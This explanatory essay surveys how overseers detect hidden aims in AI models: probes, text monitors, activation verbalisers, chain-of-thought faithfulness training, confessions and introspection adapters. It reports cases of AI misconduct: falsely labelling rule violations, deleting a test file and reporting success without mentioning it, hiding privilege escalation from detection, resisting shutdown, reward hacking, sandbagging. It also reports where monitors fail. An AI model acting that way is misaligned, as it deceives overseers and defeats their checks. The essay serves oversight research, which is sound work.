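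Goodfire compared a probe with a reader of the text and found that the probe was ahead only on recall questions. This suggests that a probe is most useful when the model has already computed something it hasn't written down. Neither study compared the two methods on a company's real traffic, so they don't show which would raise fewer false alarms there.

False alarms matter because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a text monitor then checks the flagged conversations, catching 95 percent of the harmful ones and clearing 99 percent of the others, about 94 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. The text monitor, which takes more compute, reads only about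 1 percent of the traffic. This arithmetic assumes that the probe and the text monitor make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag harmless crime fiction, for example, the text monitor will clear fewer of the false alarms.

### What the internals added in a real audit

Companies also inspect models in which nobody has planted anything. Anthropic describes several such inspections in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and put an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. The text never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser described the variable as a signal to "potential checkers" and possibly a way to cheat detection.

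Anyone who compared the script with the instructions could have caught the violation and the false label. The internals suggested a motive, but Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote.

In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The record of its actions and its reasoning revealed both the deletion and the excuse. The verbaliser's descriptions of about 10 percent of the tokens also mentioned grading, including a worry about being penalised, but it could have guessed some of this from the prompt, which said that passing the tests would earn a reward.

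In one case, the text and internals of an earlier version of Mythos conflicted. The model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it added code to a configuration file that would run with greater privileges and then delete itself. In a comment, it wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbaliser described the deletion as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone who read only the comment might have accepted that explanation, but the model had also called its approach "sneaky", which should have prompted a closer look.

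In a fourth case, the model came across the answer to its task in a database, submitted it, and wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Astral Codex Ten correctly presents the verbaliser's account of this episode as a reading taken straight from the activations, but the written reasoning was already incriminating on its own. Inspecting the internals did help clarify how the model found the answer. No features connected with wrongdoing were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

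The clearest example of something the text missed is unspoken suspicion of being tested. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed this suspicion, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4 percent were unclear. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, the verbaliser indicated suspicion in only seven. But a probe for the same suspicion was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so an overseer might get quite different figures from two internal tools.

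### Can an overseer rely on internals?

One objection is that the tools show only part of what a network computes. Astral Codex Ten recounts that teams that mapped the same model's features got different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations. The autoencoder used to examine Mythos's deletion of the test file had a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for being graded. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. An overseer who sees signs of sabotage can still investigate without understanding the rest of the network, so these gaps matter much more when the tools find nothing.

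The readings can also mislead, even when researchers test them by intervening. Nanda's example comes from Bau's own laboratory, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the old fact. Researchers later found that if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model also answered Rome. Nanda thinks the edit left the old fact in place and added a stronger one that overrode it. An overseer who used such a method to remove dangerous knowledge might only suppress it.

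A feature's name can be equally misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos tended to look for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. When researchers strengthened a feature they had labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model refused more often. They suspect the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so a high reading alone doesn't show whether the model will go ahead or refuse.

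Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their verbaliser often made false claims about the text in front of the model, such as naming a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Removing a true claim usually worsened the rebuilt activation more than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether similar patterns hold for claims about the model's thinking.

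Researchers can answer this objection by treating a reading of a model's internals as a hypothesis and looking for independent evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of their activations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the reply into English. The internals helped explain a fault that was already visible in the output, and the training data confirmed the explanation.

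Inspecting a model's internals isn't always the quickest way to explain its behaviour. When Anthropic investigated why later training had made Mythos cheat more often on tasks, it couldn't trace the change to particular internal representations. In some cases, it found an explanation by searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour instead.

#### A search that finds nothing

Finding no hidden aim is weak evidence that there isn't one, and the audit results give an idea of how weak. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden aim, and *s* the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability falls to

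*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose *p* is 10 percent. At AuditBench's best success rate, 58 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers *p* to about 4.5 percent. At the average rate for the hardest models, 22.2 percent, *p* falls only to about 8 percent. Real audits may do worse, because AuditBench allowed ten guesses and someone who knew the answer graded them.

Nanda accepts the objection. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers won't understand enough of a network to rule out deception in the rest of it, and that he doesn't expect any other method to provide a guarantee either. He compares such a guarantee to one that a person will never betray you. He still thinks a method that finds deceptive models fairly reliably would be very valuable.

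#### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers can measure success rates only when they already know what is wrong with a model, so nearly all the figures come from deliberately planted faults. Such faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training changes a small part of a model's activations in a way that people can interpret. A fault that develops gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely.

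Some planted faults may also be harder to find by asking than natural ones, because researchers trained the models not to confess. A model that never learned to describe its bias might still reveal it under varied questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models made in many ways, since nobody knows which will most resemble future models. The language-switching fault in Opus 4.6 shows that inspecting internals can help with a natural fault, but one case doesn't show how often it will.

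Internal signals can also degrade if developers train models against them.

### The case for several methods

Nanda once hoped that researchers could work out nearly everything that happens inside a network. He has since given up on that and now wants what he calls a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods such as linear probes do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

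His team also starts with the simplest method that might work. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a model with ten math problems to solve learned that it would soon be shut down, and sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. This looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the chains of thought, which suggested that the model was trying to finish the problems. When he changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the model stopped resisting, so the team didn't need to look at its internals.

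Combining methods helps more when they miss different things. Three methods that each miss half of all hidden aims will together miss one in eight if their misses are unrelated, but still half if they all miss the same ones. Asking a model to explain itself and reading its written reasoning can fail together because the same training shapes both. Methods that inspect internals should fail in other ways, so they are worth including even when their success rate is lower. But they aren't fully independent of the model either. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and Astral Codex Ten notes the obvious weakness in asking a copy of a model whether the original is plotting something.

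Using several imperfect checks could also make an overseer too confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on internals, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the dangers of relying on such research. An overseer can limit this danger by measuring how often the whole set of methods misses planted faults, and by assuming that it misses real faults more often.

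The table sets the three approaches against the four jobs that overseers have.

| Job | Asking | Reading the chain of thought | Inspecting internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour | Helps with similar cases, unless the explanation is false | Helps most when the task needs long written reasoning | Modest gains when explanations are missing or false |
| Explain one decision | Gives a hypothesis to test | Shows steps the model had to write, but can omit influences | Interventions can test a suspected influence, if the overseer can isolate it |
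| Detect a concealed aim | Direct questions often fail, but many varied prompts can work well | Good chance if the aim requires a long plan, poor if it doesn't | Can suggest unexpected aims and cheaply monitor for known ones, with some false leads |
| Show that there is no hidden aim | Cannot do this | Cannot do this, though a search is more informative on tasks the model can't do without writing | Cannot do this, though finding nothing lowers the probability somewhat |

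## Training models to describe themselves accurately

An overseer might not have to choose between asking a model and inspecting it. If experiments can establish what happens inside a model, researchers could train the model to report it. Anyone could then get the findings of an inspection by asking the model.

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) argues for this approach with an example in which a model diagnoses acid reflux and the user wants to know why. The user can already ask, but ordinary training doesn't reward an accurate answer, and only experts can use the tools that could supply one. A model that had learned to report the causes of its own decisions might reply that the user's suggestion had swayed it. Li compares this with ChatGPT, which became popular because of its chat window, years after the underlying technology was developed.

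Li also expects a model to need fewer examples than an outside tool to learn to describe its internal states, because the model already uses those states to produce language, while the tool has to learn what they mean. The model might also combine what it has learned to answer questions that nobody trained it on. Developers could also do the reverse and train a model to behave as it describes itself. A model that describes itself as ignoring users' suggestions would then learn to ignore them. She accepts that the programme is at an early stage.

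### From experiments to explanations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried the approach on open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters. They call the model under study the target and the model that describes it the explainer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run an experiment on the target and write the result as a short statement.
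2. Give the explainer the question that the experiment answered, and adjust its weights to make that statement more probable.
3. Ask the explainer about cases left out of training, and compare its answers with the experimental results.

When a model is trained to explain itself, the explainer starts as a copy of the target model. Training changes the explainer but not the target, so strictly speaking the explainer describes the model as it was before training.

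The explainers learned to answer three kinds of question:

- **What does a feature represent?** If a direction in the activations is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The explainer receives the direction itself, inserted where a word would normally go, and the correct answers come from a public database of feature labels.
- **What would patching do?** The target completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
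- **Did part of the input matter?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The table compares a trained copy of the target with a different model given the same training. For the question about features, the target was Llama-3.1-8B and the other model was Qwen3-8B. For the other two questions, the models swapped roles. The feature scores are a judge model's ratings out of 100, and the rest are percentages of answers that were fully correct.

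| Question | Trained copy of the target | Different model, same training | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training made a large difference. Removing the hint changed the target's answer in roughly half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of them. The copies also learned quickly, which matters because each feature label requires an experiment. With less than 1 percent of the labels, the Llama copy reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores on various measures, while the Qwen copy reached 24 to 66 percent.

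Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two columns as evidence that a model has special access to itself. For features, though, close relatives of the target did just as well as its copy. An earlier Llama model scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but reached 74.1 when the researchers first taught it to convert the target's activations into its own format. The advantage seems to come from storing ideas in a similar way to the target, which a related model can also do.

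The hint result has a simpler explanation. The copy can answer the question itself to work out what the target would say without the hint, whereas Llama has to guess what Qwen would say. Belinda Li's definition of privileged access is meant to exclude this kind of self-simulation. It requires a model to beat a rival that has equal resources and can use the model's inputs and outputs. An overseer who can run Qwen could learn the same thing by deleting the hint and running it again, so for this question the trained explanation only saves a second run.

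### When the model changes but the labels don't

A developer who trains a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so the labels gradually become descriptions of an earlier version. Running all the experiments again after every change would be expensive. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens if the labels stay the same. They trained Qwen3-8B to minimise

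E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ × E[KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))]

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the labelled explanation *e* for a question *q*. The second term measures how far the model's answers *y* to ordinary inputs *x* have moved from those of the original model, *p*₀, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that change.

The study used three tasks, each with a part of the input that might sway the model. The first had hints in multiple-choice questions. The second had instructions that framed a moral dilemma in the first or third person. The third had requests in which the user's stated role might affect whether the model refused. The model had to say how its response would change without that part of the input.

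The trained model's behaviour still drifted a little. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The accurate explanation of how removing the hint would affect the answer has changed from "would change to B" to "would not change". When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time on the three tasks. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It disappeared when they set λ to zero. The model then drifted much further and described its former behaviour better than its current behaviour.

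The model's explanations also tracked behaviour it had not been trained to explain. The researchers taught it answers to invented questions full of nonsense words, without explaining those answers. It then described its own responses correctly for 90.5 percent of these questions, and for 79.8 percent of nonsense questions it had never seen. A version without the nonsense training predicted these responses only at chance. In another test, the researchers trained the model on warm, empathetic replies. Such training tends to make models more eager to agree, and the model's explanations shifted along with its behaviour.

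The cause may be that the explanation reuses some of the computation behind the answer. Patches to the activations that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the limit on drift. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 showed no sign of drawing on the computation behind its answer.

The conditions for coupling are less clear. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels, coupling occurred if at least 70 percent matched the model's current behaviour, but at 60 percent the explanations stopped being accurate about either version. Yet coupling still occurred when they took every label from a Llama model whose explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53 percent of the time, although accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. Random errors may do more harm than another model's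 consistent habits. Guo and colleagues call their account incomplete. They also trained and tested each model on only one task, with one form of question, so they haven't shown that a model would learn to explain itself in general.

### Making the reasoning more informative

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the idea behind Mayne and colleagues' test into a training method for improving the chain of thought. A model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. The method also penalizes reasoning that falsely attributes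 the answer to the cue.

The method doesn't penalise following the cue, so it gives the model no incentive to hide that it did. On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. In another example, a woman told the model that she had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and that she didn't think this was wrong. Before training, the model agreed and gave general moral reasons. Afterwards, it argued in its reasoning that she was wrong, stated that it would adjust its answer to her view, and then gave the same verdict as before.

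These gains were narrow. When Hase and Potts replaced planted cues with related questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, predictions improved by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets, this happened because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning was more informative. Training on one kind of test didn't help with the other. The method also did little for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The monitor's score, which is the square root of the one Guan and colleagues use, rose from 53 to 57 percent for these cues and from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an option.

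In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to weaken the direct route by which a hint in the prompt can reach the answer without appearing in the reasoning. They do this during training, without changing the reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer as usual and is rewarded only for the answer. In one version, the training software stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt when calculating weight updates, so the information has to come through the reasoning. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning directly shape the updates.

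Jia and colleagues tested CoT Gradient on programming tasks in which models had to repair faulty code and earned reward by passing visible tests. The models learned to cheat by listing the expected answers in a lookup table. They cheated after both ordinary training and CoT Gradient, but their reasoning almost never showed it after ordinary training and nearly always did after CoT Gradient. I give this result limited weight because the "disclosure" was often just the table, written out after generic remarks about bugs. The same table was in the final code, where any overseer could see it.

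A mathematics experiment is more useful because a final answer doesn't show that a hint influenced it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed these hints about as often after training with CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. But when it followed a hint after CoT Gradient training, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90 percent of the time, while this became less common after ordinary training. The method apparently taught something more general than mentioning hints.

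But it addresses only information from the prompt. A model could still fail to mention a preference stored in its weights, such as the one for Gemini's responses in Yan and Hewitt's experiment.

### Rewarding a confession

The methods so far mostly rely on examples with known answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train without them. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a system message prompts it to write a separate report. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A judge model rewards the report for honesty alone. The report doesn't affect the score for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

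In one case, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. It then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, not just those with violations. The model would therefore have failed to confess 8.8 percent of its violations if it misbehaved half the time, or 44 percent if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

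The method assumes that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. To test this, OpenAI used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. This suggests that confessions can reveal misconduct that leaves evidence, such as a wrong word count. But a model with a hidden aim can deny it in one sentence, and the judge may have no evidence to check the denial against.

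### Accuracy that nobody can check

Training can teach accuracy only on questions where a person or a test can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose two models report accurately on hints, features and word counts, but one of them would lie about its aims. If nobody can check answers about aims, both models earn the same reward, as the two biased lenders did. An overseer could at least test the decisions of the lender that hid its bias.

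Honesty might still carry over from one kind of question to another, but the evidence is mixed. In *Looking Inward*, an early study, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and did not get better at related tasks that called for self-awareness. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy carried over to new subjects only when the form of the question stayed the same. Hase and Potts found no transfer between their two kinds of test.

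In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the harder case of models trained not to confess. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. Then they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked. They attached this adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, which they had not used to train it.

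An investigator with the adapter identified the planted behaviour 59 percent of the time. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the next-best tool reached 53 percent, and the best tool that used the model's internals reached 44 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58 percent for asking models to continue plain text, so the adapter's lead over questioning may be very small. Even so, the result shows that training a model not to confess doesn't always stop it from describing itself after further training.

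The adapter was less successful with a copy of the model that catered to the biases of automated graders. With the adapter, that copy revealed 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it. In 100 attempts, it never stated the aim that connected the behaviours. An overseer with a list of 16 odd behaviours would know that something was wrong, but might not work out the aim behind them.

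The researchers usually planted a behaviour after training the adapter, so the behaviour was new to the adapter. In another experiment, they planted two behaviours first and then trained the adapter on the faulty models. These models described the behaviours in only 8 and 10 percent of responses, compared with 22 and 26 percent in the usual order. A fault that developed during a model's original training would also be there before the adapter, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to how often a model would report a natural fault.

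False reports are also a problem. When Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter on two models that secretly performed below their ability, 33.0 percent of the responses described behaviour of this kind, but so did 15.8 percent of the responses from AuditBench models without that fault. A single such response would therefore be poor evidence, but a higher rate over many responses is a useful warning, since earlier methods had failed to detect the two underperforming models reliably.

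None of these experiments shows what would happen if a model had a reason to mislead. The AuditBench models had learned a habit of denial, which is different from inferring that honesty would threaten a goal. A model with a goal to protect could learn to describe its spelling errors perfectly while denying the goal, because being accurate about spelling wouldn't threaten it. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a model that learns to deceive would still explain itself faithfully.

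David Africa is enthusiastic about this research but shares that concern. In *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods* (Africa, 2026), he writes that developers can automate the creation of training examples for ordinary behaviour but will struggle to produce rich enough examples of deception or scheming. He also doubts that internal states always translate neatly into words. Training an explainer puts pressure on its output, and nobody has a good theory of how much pressure would corrupt it. Like Astral Codex Ten, he worries that an explainer so similar to the model it audits isn't independent of it.

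He still thinks a trained self-explanation is useful as a second signal alongside the chain of thought, because a disagreement between the two could reveal something about either. Africa's summary of the debate over faithfulness is that these methods are useful for generating hypotheses but not yet for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

### The need for independent checks

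Trained explanations depend on inspection or behavioural tests because researchers need a way to establish what is true without relying on the explanation itself. Li and colleagues used feature labels and patching for this. Guo and colleagues, like Hase and Potts, ran the model again on a changed input. Shenoy and colleagues knew the answers because they had planted the behaviours. OpenAI trained confessions without knowing the answers, but to measure how often confessions failed, it had to determine which responses had broken the instructions.

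Some of these sources are more reliable than others. Rerunning a question without its hint shows directly whether the answer changes, but a feature label is only someone's best description of when the feature is active. When Li and colleagues tested how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, the database labels scored 43.3 and the trained Llama copy scored 45.1. They attribute the difference to errors in the labels. A model can evidently learn to describe features slightly better than the noisy labels it was trained on, but researchers could discover this only by checking its descriptions against the activations.

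Behavioural tests have gaps as well. Guo and colleagues point out that a model which refuses almost every harmful request provides little to learn from, because removing part of the request rarely changes the response. The model can score well by always predicting that it would still refuse. Rare misbehaviour creates the same problem, since a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 cases can be right about the other 999 by always denying that it misbehaves.

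Li and colleagues conclude that in high-stakes settings people must always check a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous techniques. Belinda Li also expects tools that examine internal mechanisms to remain important for training and evaluating self-explanations. So the approach lets overseers inspect a model less often, but they still have to inspect it.

Training models to report accurately on themselves could save auditors a lot of testing. Suppose a lender trains its model to report whether an applicant's sex affected each decision. An auditor picks 300 decisions at random, changes the applicant's sex in each one, and finds that every report was correct. If 1 percent of all the reports were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor could reasonably trust most of the other reports without testing them,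 provided that the model couldn't tell which ones would be checked and that later applications were similar. The auditor has no equivalent way to test a model's report that it has no hidden aim, and so has no sample of verified answers to rely on.
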